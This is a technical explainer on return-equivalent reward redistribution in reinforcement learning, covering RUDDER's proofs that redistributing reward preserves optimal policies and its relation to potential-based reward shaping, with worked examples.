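# Return-equivalent reward redistribution: when moving reward in time leaves the optimal policy unchanged

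## Why move reward from one time step to another?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts toward behaviour that collects a larger total. In many tasks, most of that total arrives late. For example, a chess program gets +1 or −1 only after the last move, and that number doesn't show which of the forty earlier moves won or lost the game.

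Reward redistribution responds to this problem by moving reward between the time steps of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) while keeping the episode's total fixed. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) built a learning algorithm on this idea in *RUDDER* (short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards"). They call two decision processes return-equivalent when the processes differ only in reward and each policy has the same expected total reward in both. They prove that return-equivalent processes have the same optimal policies.

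### States, policies and returns

The usual vocabulary is that of the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). At each time step, the environment is in some state *s*, the agent picks an action *a*, and the environment returns a reward *r* and a next state *s′*. The agent picks actions using a policy π, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

The task is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore contain everything about the past that affects the future. In the textbook's version of blackjack, the state consists of the player's current sum, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player holds an ace that can still count as 11. This is enough because the deck is infinite. With a finite deck, the cards already on the table would change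 the odds, so the state would have to include them.

The return of an episode with *T* steps is the sum of all its rewards:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

The reward-to-go at a step is the sum of rewards from that step to the end. Textbooks often use "return" for both this sum and the sum over the whole episode. Many treatments also discount rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. RUDDER's main theory sets γ to 1, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, and "return" on its own means the undiscounted sum.

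The Q-value of an action, q^π(s, a), is the expected reward-to-go, including the reward for *a* itself, when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy π. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Sutton and Barto require this to hold from every state, while Arjona-Medina and colleagues require it only from the start of the episode; the difference matters only in states that the policy never reaches. An agent that knew the Q-values of an optimal policy could act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q-value in each state. Most of the work in reinforcement learning goes into estimating these Q-values or finding good policies without them.

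### How learning methods use reward

In Monte Carlo estimation, the most literal approach, the agent plays whole episodes and averages the reward-to-go that followed each state and action. In blackjack, where every reward before the end of the hand is zero, Sutton and Barto obtained a very good approximation of one fixed policy's values from 500,000 simulated games. With enough episodes, the averages are accurate wherever in the episode the reward fell, because they are computed only from observed totals. However, the agent can't update its estimates until the episode ends.

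Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates after every step. Let V(s) be the current estimate of the reward-to-go from state *s*, and let α be a step size between 0 and 1. After a move from *s* to *s′* with reward *r*, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + V(s′) − V(s) ]

The target, r + V(s′), contains another estimate. Basing one estimate on another is called bootstrapping. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates it with a drive home from work. On leaving the highway, the driver expects to be home in 15 minutes, but gets stuck behind a truck and takes 23. With α = ½, a Monte Carlo update adds half of the 8-minute error to the estimate, but only once the driver is home. The TD update uses the next prediction instead. Ten minutes after the exit, behind the truck, the driver expects another 10 minutes, so the target for the exit estimate is 20 minutes, and the estimate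 immediately rises by 2.5.

Bootstrapping relies on the Markov property, as a small example in Sutton and Barto shows. One of eight episodes starts in state A, moves to state B with reward 0, and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Monte Carlo estimates the value of A as 0, because the only episode that visited A had a return of 0. TD, run repeatedly on the same data until it converges, estimates it as ¾, because A led to B and six of the eight visits to B were followed by a reward of 1. The TD estimate should predict new episodes better if the process is Markov, but it may well be worse if the reward after B depends on how the episode reached B.

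Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, applies the same kind of update to Q-values and assumes the best available action at the next step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ possible in s′. The agent can therefore explore with one policy while its estimates approach the values of the optimal one. In an MDP with a table of Q-values, convergence is certain as long as the agent keeps trying every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

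Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The classic version, REINFORCE, runs an episode and then, for each action taken, shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that makes that action more probable, in proportion to the reward-to-go that followed. An action followed by a large reward-to-go therefore gets a large update, even if it did not contribute to that reward. Implementers usually subtract a baseline from the reward-to-go, such as an estimate of the state's value. If the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and can make the updates much less noisy.

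### What delay does to them

All these methods work in principle when the reward comes at the end of the episode, but they may need a great many episodes. Monte Carlo and TD are slow for different reasons.

The problem with Monte Carlo estimates is their variance. The *Blog post to RUDDER*, an informal explanation by the method's developers, uses the example of someone who repairs and sells pocket watches and has to decide whether a particular brand is worth repairing. The sale price is known, but the costs of repair and delivery are not. Snow, traffic jams and flat tires affect delivery costs regardless of the brand, and the Monte Carlo estimate for "repair this watch" has to average over all this variation. Suppose the brand makes a difference of 5 dollars and the weather and traffic add noise with a standard deviation of 50 dollars. It then takes 100 deliveries to bring the standard error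 of the average down to 5 dollars, which is still as large as the difference itself.

The variance of the reward-to-go from a state-action pair can be written recursively as the sum of three terms: the variance of the immediate reward, the variance from not knowing which state and action come next, and the expected variance of the reward-to-go from that next pair. Noise late in the episode therefore adds variance to the estimate for every earlier decision that could lead to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the number of affected estimates can grow exponentially with the length of the delay.

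TD learning avoids much of this noise because its target uses only one step of experience. But it introduces bias, because the early estimates are wrong and corrections spread back from the reward one step at a time. Suppose all Q-values start at zero and the only reward, *r*, comes at the end. In the first episode, only the Q-value of the last state-action pair changes, to αr. In the next episode, the value of the pair before it can change, to α²r. In general, the pair *i* steps before the end can get its first correction only after *i* further episodes, and that correction has size α^(i+1) r. With α = 0.1 and a reward of 100, the first correction five steps from the end is 0.0001.

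If the agent follows the same path every time and the reward is always 100, though, the corrections add up, and that same estimate is above 50 by the sixtieth episode. The RUDDER paper's stronger claim, that the number of updates grows exponentially with the delay, applies to agents whose path varies at random between episodes. In that case, a correction reaches an early state only when the agent happens to move from that state to a successor whose value has already changed. For a fixed path and a fixed step size, the paper cites a milder result, that the number of updates grows faster than quadratically.

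A common remedy is the eligibility trace, which sends each correction back along the whole episode at once but multiplies it by a factor λ for each step back. At λ = 0.9, the setting in RUDDER's experiments on small artificial tasks, a state-action pair 100 steps before the reward receives less than 0.003 percent of the correction.

TD is not slower than Monte Carlo in general. Sutton and Barto report that TD is usually more accurate on stochastic tasks. They found it consistently more accurate on a random walk over five states, where the only nonzero reward comes at one end, although the delay in that task is short.

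In another example from the *Blog post to RUDDER*, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The expected return jumps when the agent picks up the key and again when it opens the door, and stays flat in between, possibly for thousands of steps. Moving the treasure's reward to those jumps would reward the agent when it takes the actions that earn it.

### Why not just add hints?

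Leaving the late reward where it is and adding extra reward for signs of progress can change what the agent learns to do, because the agent maximises the total. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they added a bonus for progress toward the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop. Part of every lap headed toward the goal, so the agent received the bonus again on each lap, and reaching the goal would have ended the bonuses.

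*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) attributes well-known failures in hint design to bonuses that are not potential-based. A potential-based bonus is the difference in some function of the state before and after a move. Sutton and Barto prefer to leave the reward signal unchanged and put the designer's guess into the initial value estimates, where later experience can correct it.

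Unlike a hint, redistribution creates no new reward. Riding the bicycle in a loop was attractive because it raised the total reward. If any reward added at one step is subtracted from another step of the same episode, a loop can't raise the total this way.

### A two-step task

At step one of a two-step task, the agent chooses K, which earns 4, or N, which earns 0. Both lead to the same state. At step two, the agent chooses x, which earns 1, or y, which earns 2, and the episode ends. There are four possible episodes, and the best is K followed by y, with a return of 6.

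The table lists each episode's rewards at steps one and two in the original task and under two redistributions. One redistribution gives the total reward at the end, and the other gives half of it at each step.

| Actions | Original | All at the end | Half at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, x | 4, then 1 | 0, then 5 | 2.5, then 2.5 | 5 |
| K, y | 4, then 2 | 0, then 6 | 3, then 3 | 6 |
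| N, x | 0, then 1 | 0, then 1 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 1 |
| N, y | 0, then 2 | 0, then 2 | 1, then 1 | 2 |

The last column is the same for all three versions. A hint, such as a bonus of 2 for choosing x, would change it by raising the first total to 7, which would make K followed by x the best plan.

But moving the reward changes what the learner experiences. In the original task, x always gives a reward of 1 and y always gives 2, so trying each once is enough to show that y is better. With all reward at the end, x gives 5 or 1 and y gives 6 or 2, depending on the first action, which the second state does not record. An agent that has tried x once after K and y once after N has seen 5 for x and 2 for y, and would conclude that x is better. If half the total reward is given at each step, the first reward after K is 2.5 or 3, depending on a choice the agent has not made yet, so nobody can calculate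 it until the episode is over.

If the totals never change, does the best policy stay the same, and will a learner still find it?

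## What makes two decision processes return-equivalent, and why do they share optimal policies?

Return-equivalent decision processes have the same optimal policies. The proof takes only a few lines because it follows mostly from the definitions, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues give in the appendix to the RUDDER paper.

### Rewards that depend on the whole sequence

In the two-step task with all reward at the end, that reward depends on the first action. The second state does not record this action, so the task is no longer an MDP. A theory that covered only MDPs would exclude even this simple redistribution.

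Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore work with a wider class, sequence-Markov decision processes (SDPs). An SDP is a finite decision process whose reward may depend on the whole sequence of states and actions. Its transitions and policy are still Markov, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the policy depends only on the current state. Every MDP is also an SDP.

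Another option is to put the missing information into the state. The RUDDER appendix does this for the case where all reward moves to the end, by adding a running total of the reward earned so far. After K the running total is 4, so the enlarged state and the action y together determine the final payment of 6. This makes the reward Markov again, but there are more states to learn about. It doesn't work for the version that pays half at each step, because the first reward there depends on a later choice, which no record of the past contains. RUDDER also allows non-Markov rewards because its target redistribution, which leaves no expected future reward, generally requires them.

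### The definitions

Let P and P′ be two processes with the same states, actions and transition probabilities, differing only in their rewards. Let τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T) be a complete sequence of states and actions, and let G and G′ be the returns in P and P′.

P and P′ are return-equivalent if every policy has the same expected return in both:

E_π[G] = E_π[G′] for every policy π

They are strictly return-equivalent if every complete sequence has the same expected return in both:

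E[G | τ] = E[G′ | τ] for every sequence τ

The strict definition still contains an expectation because the reward may be random even when the states and actions are known.

A reward redistribution is a fixed procedure that spreads either the realised or the expected return of a sequence over its steps. Suppose a sequence ends with a reward of 0 or 10, decided by a fair coin flip that isn't recorded in any state. Redistributing the realised return gives a total of 10 in some episodes and 0 in others, while redistributing the expected return gives a total of 5 every time. Both satisfy the strict definition. Using the expected return removes the coin's noise from the learner's data, but it requires knowing or estimating the average.

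A redistribution is causal if the expected reward at each step depends only on what has happened up to that step:

E[R_t | s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T] = E[R_t | s₁, a₁, …, s_t, a_t]

Giving the whole reward at the end is causal, unlike giving half at each step, because by then the whole sequence is in the past. Strict return-equivalence doesn't require causality, but learners that use the reward-to-go can go wrong without it.

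*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) redistributes reward in a way that is both causal and strictly return-equivalent. It scores each partial sequence by how closely it matches a few successful demonstrations, and the reward at each step is the change in that score. After the last step, the agent receives one more reward, equal to the original return minus the sum of the earlier rewards, so the total equals the original return even if the scores are poor.

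### The proof

The probability that policy π produces the sequence τ is

p_π(τ) = p(s₁) π(a₁ | s₁) p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) π(a₂ | s₂) … π(a_T | s_T)

No factor in this product contains a reward. The same policy therefore produces each sequence equally often in P and P′.

A policy's expected return is the average over sequences, weighted by these probabilities:

E_π[G] = Σ_τ p_π(τ) E[G | τ]

If P and P′ are strictly return-equivalent, replacing G with G′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the two processes have the same expected return under every policy. Strict return-equivalence therefore implies return-equivalence, which is RUDDER's Proposition A3.

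Each policy has the same expected return in both processes, so the same policies maximise it. This is Proposition A4, and Propositions A5 and A6 repeat the two results for MDPs. By definition, a redistribution keeps every sequence's return, or its expected return, so the new process is always strictly return-equivalent to the original. The two processes therefore have the same optimal policies, which is Theorem 1 of the RUDDER paper.

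In the two-step task, if the agent chooses K with probability p and y with probability q, its expected return is 4p + q + 1 in all three versions. This is highest when p = q = 1, so the optimal policy in each version is to choose K and then y.

The equality also holds partway through an episode. Lemma A3 in the RUDDER appendix shows this by fixing the first few states and actions and averaging over all the ways the episode could continue. The continuations have the same probabilities in both processes, so the expected return given the partial sequence is the same too. If the agent has chosen K and is about to choose y, its expected return, including the reward already received, is 6 in every version. The reward still to come is 2 in the original task, 6 if all the reward arrives at the end, and 3 if half arrives at each step.

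### What the proof does not need

The argument holds regardless of when the reward arrives or whether the redistribution rewards the actions that mattered. A rule that gives the whole return at a randomly chosen step would still preserve return-equivalence. The rule can also change between episodes, as RUDDER's does during training, because every version leaves each sequence's total reward unchanged. Under strict return-equivalence, the argument also covers non-Markov policies, because a policy that depends on earlier states and actions still produces each sequence with the same probability in both processes. The argument fails for an agent that takes past rewards as an input, because moving the rewards changes what the agent observes and may therefore change how it acts.

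The proof requires so little that it transfers easily to other settings. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats it for tasks where the agent sees only part of the state, and *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeats it for teams of agents. *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026) contains a version for discounted rewards, in which each segment of an episode keeps the same discounted sum of rewards.

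Because every policy keeps its expected return, the two processes also rank all policies in the same order, with the same gaps between them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains that the full order matters in practice because many learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best policy. Suppose a change to the two-step task left the return for K, y at 6 but raised N, y to 5 and cut K, x to 0. The best plan would be the same, but a learner that settled for second best would now choose N, y, which is worth 2 in the original task, instead of K, x, which is worth 5.

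*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) contains a partial converse. Suppose that, for given transitions, adding a fixed extra reward F preserves the optimal policies whatever the original reward is. It must then do so when the original reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal in that case, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone. The expected total of F is therefore the same for all policies, so adding F shifts every expected return by the same constant and preserves the ranking of policies as well as the optimum. The original and modified processes are return-equivalent when that constant is zero.

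### Equal on average, but not in each episode

Two processes can be return-equivalent without being strictly return-equivalent. Suppose an agent chooses between actions a and b, and b always earns 1.5. After a, a fair coin determines whether the next state is "heads" or "tails". In P, action a earns 1 either way. In P′, it earns 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Every policy has the same expected return in P and P′, but the sequence "a, then heads" has a return of 1 in P and 2 in P′.

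Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. It changes the reward for individual next states but keeps the average reward for each state and action fixed. Unlike RUDDER, which moves reward within an episode, it moves reward between possible episodes.

The distinction matters when the transition probabilities change. If the coin becomes biased and lands heads 90 percent of the time, action a is worth 1 in P and 1.8 in P′. The best action is then b in P and a in P′. Strict return-equivalence would still hold, because each sequence keeps its expected return regardless of its probability. For the weaker form, Skalse and colleagues prove that an S′-redistribution that leaves the optimal policy unchanged in one environment can give an action any expected reward in another, wherever the transition probabilities differ.

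Later papers do not always distinguish between the definitions. *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses "return-equivalent" for the strict form. Wang and colleagues define the term by the expected returns of policies, but add that each trajectory's total reward stays the same. Their definition does not guarantee this, because in the coin example every policy keeps its expected return while some trajectories' totals change.

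### Increasing functions of the return

Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that the definition can be loosened so that the expected return in one process is a strictly monotonic function f of the expected return in the other, rather than equal to it. The function must be increasing, because f(x) = −x is also strictly monotonic but turns the worst policy into the best. An increasing f can change the expected returns but preserves the ranking of policies.

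For example, suppose an agent acts twice in a single state, choosing action a with probability p each time. In P, the agent receives a reward of ½ for each a, so the expected return is p. In P′, it receives a reward of 1 at the end if it chose a both times, so the expected return is p². Ranking the policies by expected return gives the same order in both processes, with f(x) = x².

This freedom mostly disappears if the agent may flip a fair coin at the start and follow one of two policies for the whole episode. Mixing "always a" with "never a" gives an expected return of ½ in both processes, whereas f(½) is ¼. In both processes, the expected return of such a mixture is the average of the two policies' expected returns, so f must be a straight line. The extension then permits only rescaling by a positive factor and adding a constant.

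*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides credit among the actions of an episode using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The credits add up to the episode's return minus the return that actions from a baseline policy would have earned. If the baseline policy is fixed, every policy's expected total credit is its expected return minus the same constant, so the policies keep the same ranking. In training, however, the current policy serves as its own baseline. The expected total credit is then zero for every policy, so the argument from equal returns no longer applies, and the paper gives a separate theorem to show that the optimal policy is preserved.

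The function f must act on a policy's expected return, not on the return of each episode. Suppose a safe action gives a return of 4, and a risky one gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The risky action has the higher expected return, 5 against 4. Taking the square root of these expected returns gives about 2.24 and 2, so the risky action is still optimal. But taking the square root of each episode's return before averaging gives about 1.58 for the risky action and 2 for the safe one, so the safe action becomes optimal.

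In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) treat these as two different objectives, which agree when the function is linear but can differ when it is not. For example, a company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about the average result, while a patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about the outcome of that treatment.

For an agent with the patient's kind of objective, the choice of action can depend on whether the expected or the realised return is redistributed. If no state records the outcome of the gamble, redistributing the expected return pays 5 after every risky choice. This raises the average square root of the payment from 1.58 to 2.24, so the agent switches to the risky action. Redistributing the realised return keeps the payments of 0 and 10, so the agent still chooses the safe action. Theorem 1 covers both kinds of redistribution,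 but only for agents that maximise the expected return itself.

### What stays the same and what changes

The table compares the three versions of the two-step task. Its last three rows describe the reward-to-go from the second state, which does not record the first choice. These rows assume that the agent chooses K half the time.

| | Original | All at the end | Half at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
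| Expected return of K, then y | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gain in expected return from choosing y instead of x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q-value of y | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Q-value of y minus Q-value of x | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the reward-to-go after y | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The objective, the ranking of policies and the gradient of the expected return are the same in every version. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy increases that return most. In this task, the expected return rises by 4 per unit of p and by 1 per unit of q. An agent that could calculate the gradient exactly would follow the same path whichever version it trained on. Real learners estimate it from sampled episodes, and the noise in their estimates depends on when the reward arrives.

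Redistributing reward does not preserve Q-values. When all reward moves to the end and the state includes the running total, the Q-value of every action rises by the reward already earned (RUDDER, Proposition A8). After K, the Q-value of x rises from 1 to 5 and that of y from 2 to 6, so the gap between them stays at 1. Other redistributions can also change the gap, as the last column shows.

Return-equivalent processes can also differ in how quickly agents learn. Wang and colleagues delayed the rewards in two tasks without changing the optimal policy, then trained agents for a million steps with ten random seeds per setting. Longer delays led to lower returns in one task, but returns showed no steady decline in the other, which involved balancing a pole on a cart. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.9 and enlarged each delayed reward to cancel the discounting, by a factor of about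 2.3 for an eight-step delay. The larger rewards, as well as the delay, may have made learning harder.

A shared optimum also doesn't mean that training will reach it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that RUDDER's learning process converges under standard assumptions, but they acknowledge that convergence to an optimal policy is hard to prove because the process can settle at a stable point that isn't optimal. Two runs on return-equivalent tasks can therefore end with different policies.

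Finally, return-equivalent redistribution preserves the original return, including any mistakes in it. Skalse and colleagues note that it is often difficult to design a reward function that reliably encourages the right behaviour in real tasks. If the reward in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle experiment were redistributed, with the progress bonus included, riding in a loop would earn as much as before.

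## Is potential-based shaping a special case, or the same thing?

Potential-based shaping, which long predates RUDDER, changes rewards without changing the optimal policies. It adds to each reward the change in a potential, a number that a designer assigns to every state. Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward redistribution. In undiscounted episodes, every causal redistribution is also a form of shaping if the potential may depend on everything that has happened so far.

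### The theorem and its converse

Let Φ(s) be the potential of state *s*. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, shaping adds this amount to the original reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an agent walks along a row of four positions toward a goal. Every step earns −1, except that the step from the fourth position to the goal earns 100. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal, with no penalty for stepping back. One step forward and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1, so walking back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Suppose the designer instead gives the four positions the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. With γ = 1, a step forward between two of the four positions still adds 3, but a step back subtracts 3. The round trip then earns −2, as in the original task.

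Over a whole episode, the potentials of the states in between cancel. If the agent passes through states s₁, …, s_T and the episode ends in s_{T+1}, the shaping rewards add up to

Σ γ^(t−1) [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s₁)

where *t* runs from 1 to *T*. In the walk from the first position to the goal, the sum is 9 − 0 = 9, however often the agent turns back.

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies. Their proof takes the equation that the optimal Q-values satisfy and subtracts Φ(s) from both sides. The result is the same equation for the shaped task, so

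Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The identity also holds for any fixed policy, so a policy that falls 2 short of the optimum in the original task also falls 2 short in the shaped one. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in 1975.

Conversely, potential-based rewards are the only extra rewards sure to preserve the optimal policies, "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", as Ng and colleagues put it. Suppose an extra reward adds up to 3 along one two-step route from A to B and to 1 along another. No potential Φ produces these sums, because both would have to equal γ²Φ(B) − Φ(A). With γ = 1, if the original reward favours the second route by 1, the extra reward makes the agent switch to the first. A designer who knows nothing about the environment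 cannot rule this out.

The original proof assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* replaces this with the weaker condition that whenever a state has two possible successors, two different actions could lead to them. The converse therefore holds even if the designer knows that the task is a grid with no jumps between distant squares, but doesn't know where the walls are. It fails when the designer knows the environment completely. In the two-step task from the earlier sections, a bonus of 1 for choosing K preserves the optimal policy but is not potential-based, because K and N lead to the same state.

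The converse also covers only extra rewards that depend on the current state, the action and the next state. So a redistribution whose rewards depend on earlier steps can preserve the optimal policies in every environment without contradicting the converse.

### Why the potential must end at zero

After the sum telescopes, only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The first does not affect which policy is optimal, because the agent does not choose where it starts. In a discounted task that never ends, the last term vanishes because γ^T shrinks to zero. In a finite episode, though, the agent's actions affect which state comes last, so that state's potential can change which policy is optimal.

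*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates the problem with a choice between two goals, one with reward 0 and potential 1000, the other with reward 100 and potential 10. The agent's current state has a potential of 0, so without discounting the shaped rewards are 1000 and 110, and the agent prefers the goal that earns nothing. It does so for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

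Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward for the final move to zero. But if the states just before the two goals have potentials of 1000 and 10, the agent still collects the difference on its way there. His solution is to set the potential of the final state to zero. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(s_T), which cancels the potential the agent has built up. With both goals at zero, the shaped rewards in the example are 0 and 100, as they should be. The rule applies only to episodes that end in the state, which can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

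For undiscounted tasks, Ng and colleagues assume a single end state and give it a potential of zero. The walk along four positions breaks this rule because its goal has a potential of 9, but there is only one goal, so every completed episode gains the same amount. Subtracting 9 from every potential gives −9, −6, −3, 0 and 0 and leaves every shaping reward unchanged.

RUDDER's strict return-equivalence requires the potential to be zero at the start too. In the walk, the direct route from the first position returns 97 before shaping and 106 after.

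### Potentials that depend on actions

A designer may want to recommend actions, not just states. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed two ways of doing this with a potential Φ(s, a), which Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe in their review of shaping methods:

- Look-ahead advice: F_t = γΦ(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t, a_t)
- Look-back advice: F_t = Φ(s_t, a_t) − γ⁻¹Φ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

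Look-ahead advice adds an action's potential to the reward one step before the agent takes the action, then subtracts it when the agent takes it. In the two-step task with γ = 1, let y have a potential of 3 and every other action a potential of 0. K followed by y now earns 7 and then −1, instead of 4 and then 2. K followed by x still earns 4 and then 1. The totals are 6 and 5, as before. But in the second state y is now worth −1 and x is worth 1, so an agent that picks the action with the larger Q-value picks x.

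Each action's Q-value has fallen by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them. This gives 2 for y and 1 for x. Arjona-Medina and colleagues classify look-ahead advice as a non-causal redistribution because the reward at one step depends on the next action. A later method by Harutyunyan and colleagues used look-ahead potentials that change over time. Forbes and colleagues report a 2022 proof that this method preserves the optimal choice only for the first action of an episode.

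Look-back advice applies the potential after the agent has acted. Suppose K has a potential of 3 and every other action 0. Choosing K earns 7, and the next step subtracts 3 whatever the agent does, so x earns −2 and y earns −1. The gap between them is still 1, and the agent needs no correction. The drawback is that the reward depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, which makes it second-order Markov in RUDDER's terms, like RUDDER's own optimal redistribution.

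### RUDDER's constant

For shaping to count as a redistribution, the shaping rewards must sum to zero in every episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues try to achieve this by subtracting a constant from the potential:

c = (Φ(first) − γ^T Φ(last)) / (1 − γ^T)

Here "first" and "last" are the first and last state-action pairs of the episode. Replacing Φ with Φ − c changes the sum of the shaping rewards to γ^T Φ(last) − Φ(first) + c(1 − γ^T), which is zero.

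However, c depends on how the episode ends. In Grześ's example with γ = 0.9, it is −9000 for an episode that reaches the first goal and −90 for one that reaches the second. The shaped rewards are 900 and 109 before any correction, and subtracting a fixed c from all the potentials adds 0.1c to each, so the agent prefers the first goal for every fixed c. Using a separate c for each episode restores the totals, but it changes every step's reward by (1 − γ)c. The first reward then depends on where the episode will end, so the redistribution is no longer causal.

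At γ = 1, the setting of RUDDER's main theory, the formula divides by zero. A different formula would not help, because subtracting a constant from an undiscounted potential leaves every difference unchanged, as in the walk along four positions, and so leaves their sum unchanged too. According to the *Blog post to RUDDER*, the subtraction makes the shaping rewards sum to zero while keeping all of them unchanged, but this is possible only if they already summed to zero.

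The same part of the appendix gives a repair that works, which is to add a new start state and a new end state, both with zero potential. The move out of the new start state then adds γ times the first potential to the reward, and the move into the new end state subtracts the last potential. The discounted shaping rewards now sum to zero for every γ, including 1. In Grześ's example without discounting, the first goal gives a reward of 1000 on arrival and −1000 on the extra final move, while the second gives 110 and then −10, so the totals are again 0 and 100. With this repair, shaping by state potentials or look-back advice is a special case of causal redistribution. *Reward Shaping* gets the same result for the end of the episode by subtracting the last state's potential from the final reward.

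### From redistribution back to shaping

Now take any redistribution with exact totals and γ = 1. Let R_t be the original reward at step *t* and R′_t the new one, and keep a running sum of the differences:

H_t = (R′₁ − R₁) + (R′₂ − R₂) + … + (R′_t − R_t)

The sum starts at H₀ = 0, and because both versions have the same total, it ends at H_T = 0. Subtracting one running sum from the next gives

R′_t = R_t + H_t − H_{t−1}

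This is the shaping formula with H as the potential. H measures how far the accumulated new rewards exceed the accumulated old ones, and it is negative when they fall short. If both sets of rewards are causal, H_t depends only on what has happened up to step *t*, so it is a history potential. When rewards are random, the same derivation works if we use their expected values given the history or include the realised rewards in the history.

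Adding up the equation from step *t* to the end shows what happens to later decisions:

new reward-to-go = old reward-to-go − H_{t−1}

H_{t−1} is already fixed when the agent chooses its action at step *t*, so all available actions lose the same amount, just as they all lose Φ(s) in the 1999 theorem. For an agent that sees only the current state, the loss is the average of H_{t−1} over the ways of reaching that state, which is also the same for every action.

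In the two-step task, H after the first step has these values:

| Actions | All at the end | Half at each step |
|---|---|---|
| K, x | 0 − 4 = −4 | 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 |
| K, y | 0 − 4 = −4 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| N, x | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| N, y | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

When all reward arrives at the end, H is minus the reward the agent would have earned so far. H is −4 after K and 0 after N, but the second state is the same in both cases, so H cannot be a function of the state alone. If the state also includes the running total of that reward, H becomes an ordinary state potential, Φ(s), equal to minus the running total. The identity Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) then gives the earlier result that delaying the reward raises every Q-value by the reward already earned.

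When half the reward arrives at each step, H after step one depends on the action at step two, so it is no longer a history potential, though the equation still holds within each episode. Switching from x to y raises H by 0.5. Since H is subtracted from the reward-to-go, the gap between the two actions shrinks from 1 to 0.5. Any redistribution satisfies the algebra, so the converse is useful only when the redistribution is causal.

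### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Forbes and colleagues reached almost the same class of rewards from another direction. They study intrinsic motivation, which means extra rewards for things like visiting unfamiliar states. These bonuses can change the optimal policy, so the method pays each bonus and takes it back later in the episode. A matching function m_{t,i} specifies what share of the bonus from step *i* the agent returns at step *t*. Without discounting, the agent receives

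F′_t = F_t − (m_{t,1} F₁ + … + m_{t,t} F_t)

In generalized reward matching, the shares subtracted for each bonus must add up to 1, and no share may be subtracted before the bonus is given. The bonuses themselves may not depend on future actions. Under these conditions, the adjusted bonuses are potential-based and preserve the optimal policies (Theorem 5.1).

The potential in their proof includes bonuses that the agent has not received yet, but at γ = 1 those terms cancel, so the potential does not require knowledge of the future. Apart from a constant, it equals the part of the past bonuses that has not yet been offset, which is exactly the running sum H. Conversely, any causal redistribution fits their scheme if we treat R′_t − R_t as the bonus at each step before the last and subtract the accumulated total at the last step. Without discounting, generalized reward matching and causal redistribution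 therefore describe the same changes to the reward.

Theorem 5.2 in the same paper goes further and claims that every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies has an equivalent matched form. This is slightly too strong. Matched bonuses always sum to zero, whereas a potential that starts at 5 and ends at 0 adds −5 to every episode. That does not change the optimal policies, but no matching function can produce it. The proof assumes that the agent never returns a bonus in full at the step where it receives it, which is impossible at the last step because there is no later step at which to return the rest. The claim is correct if the potential must both start and end at zero.

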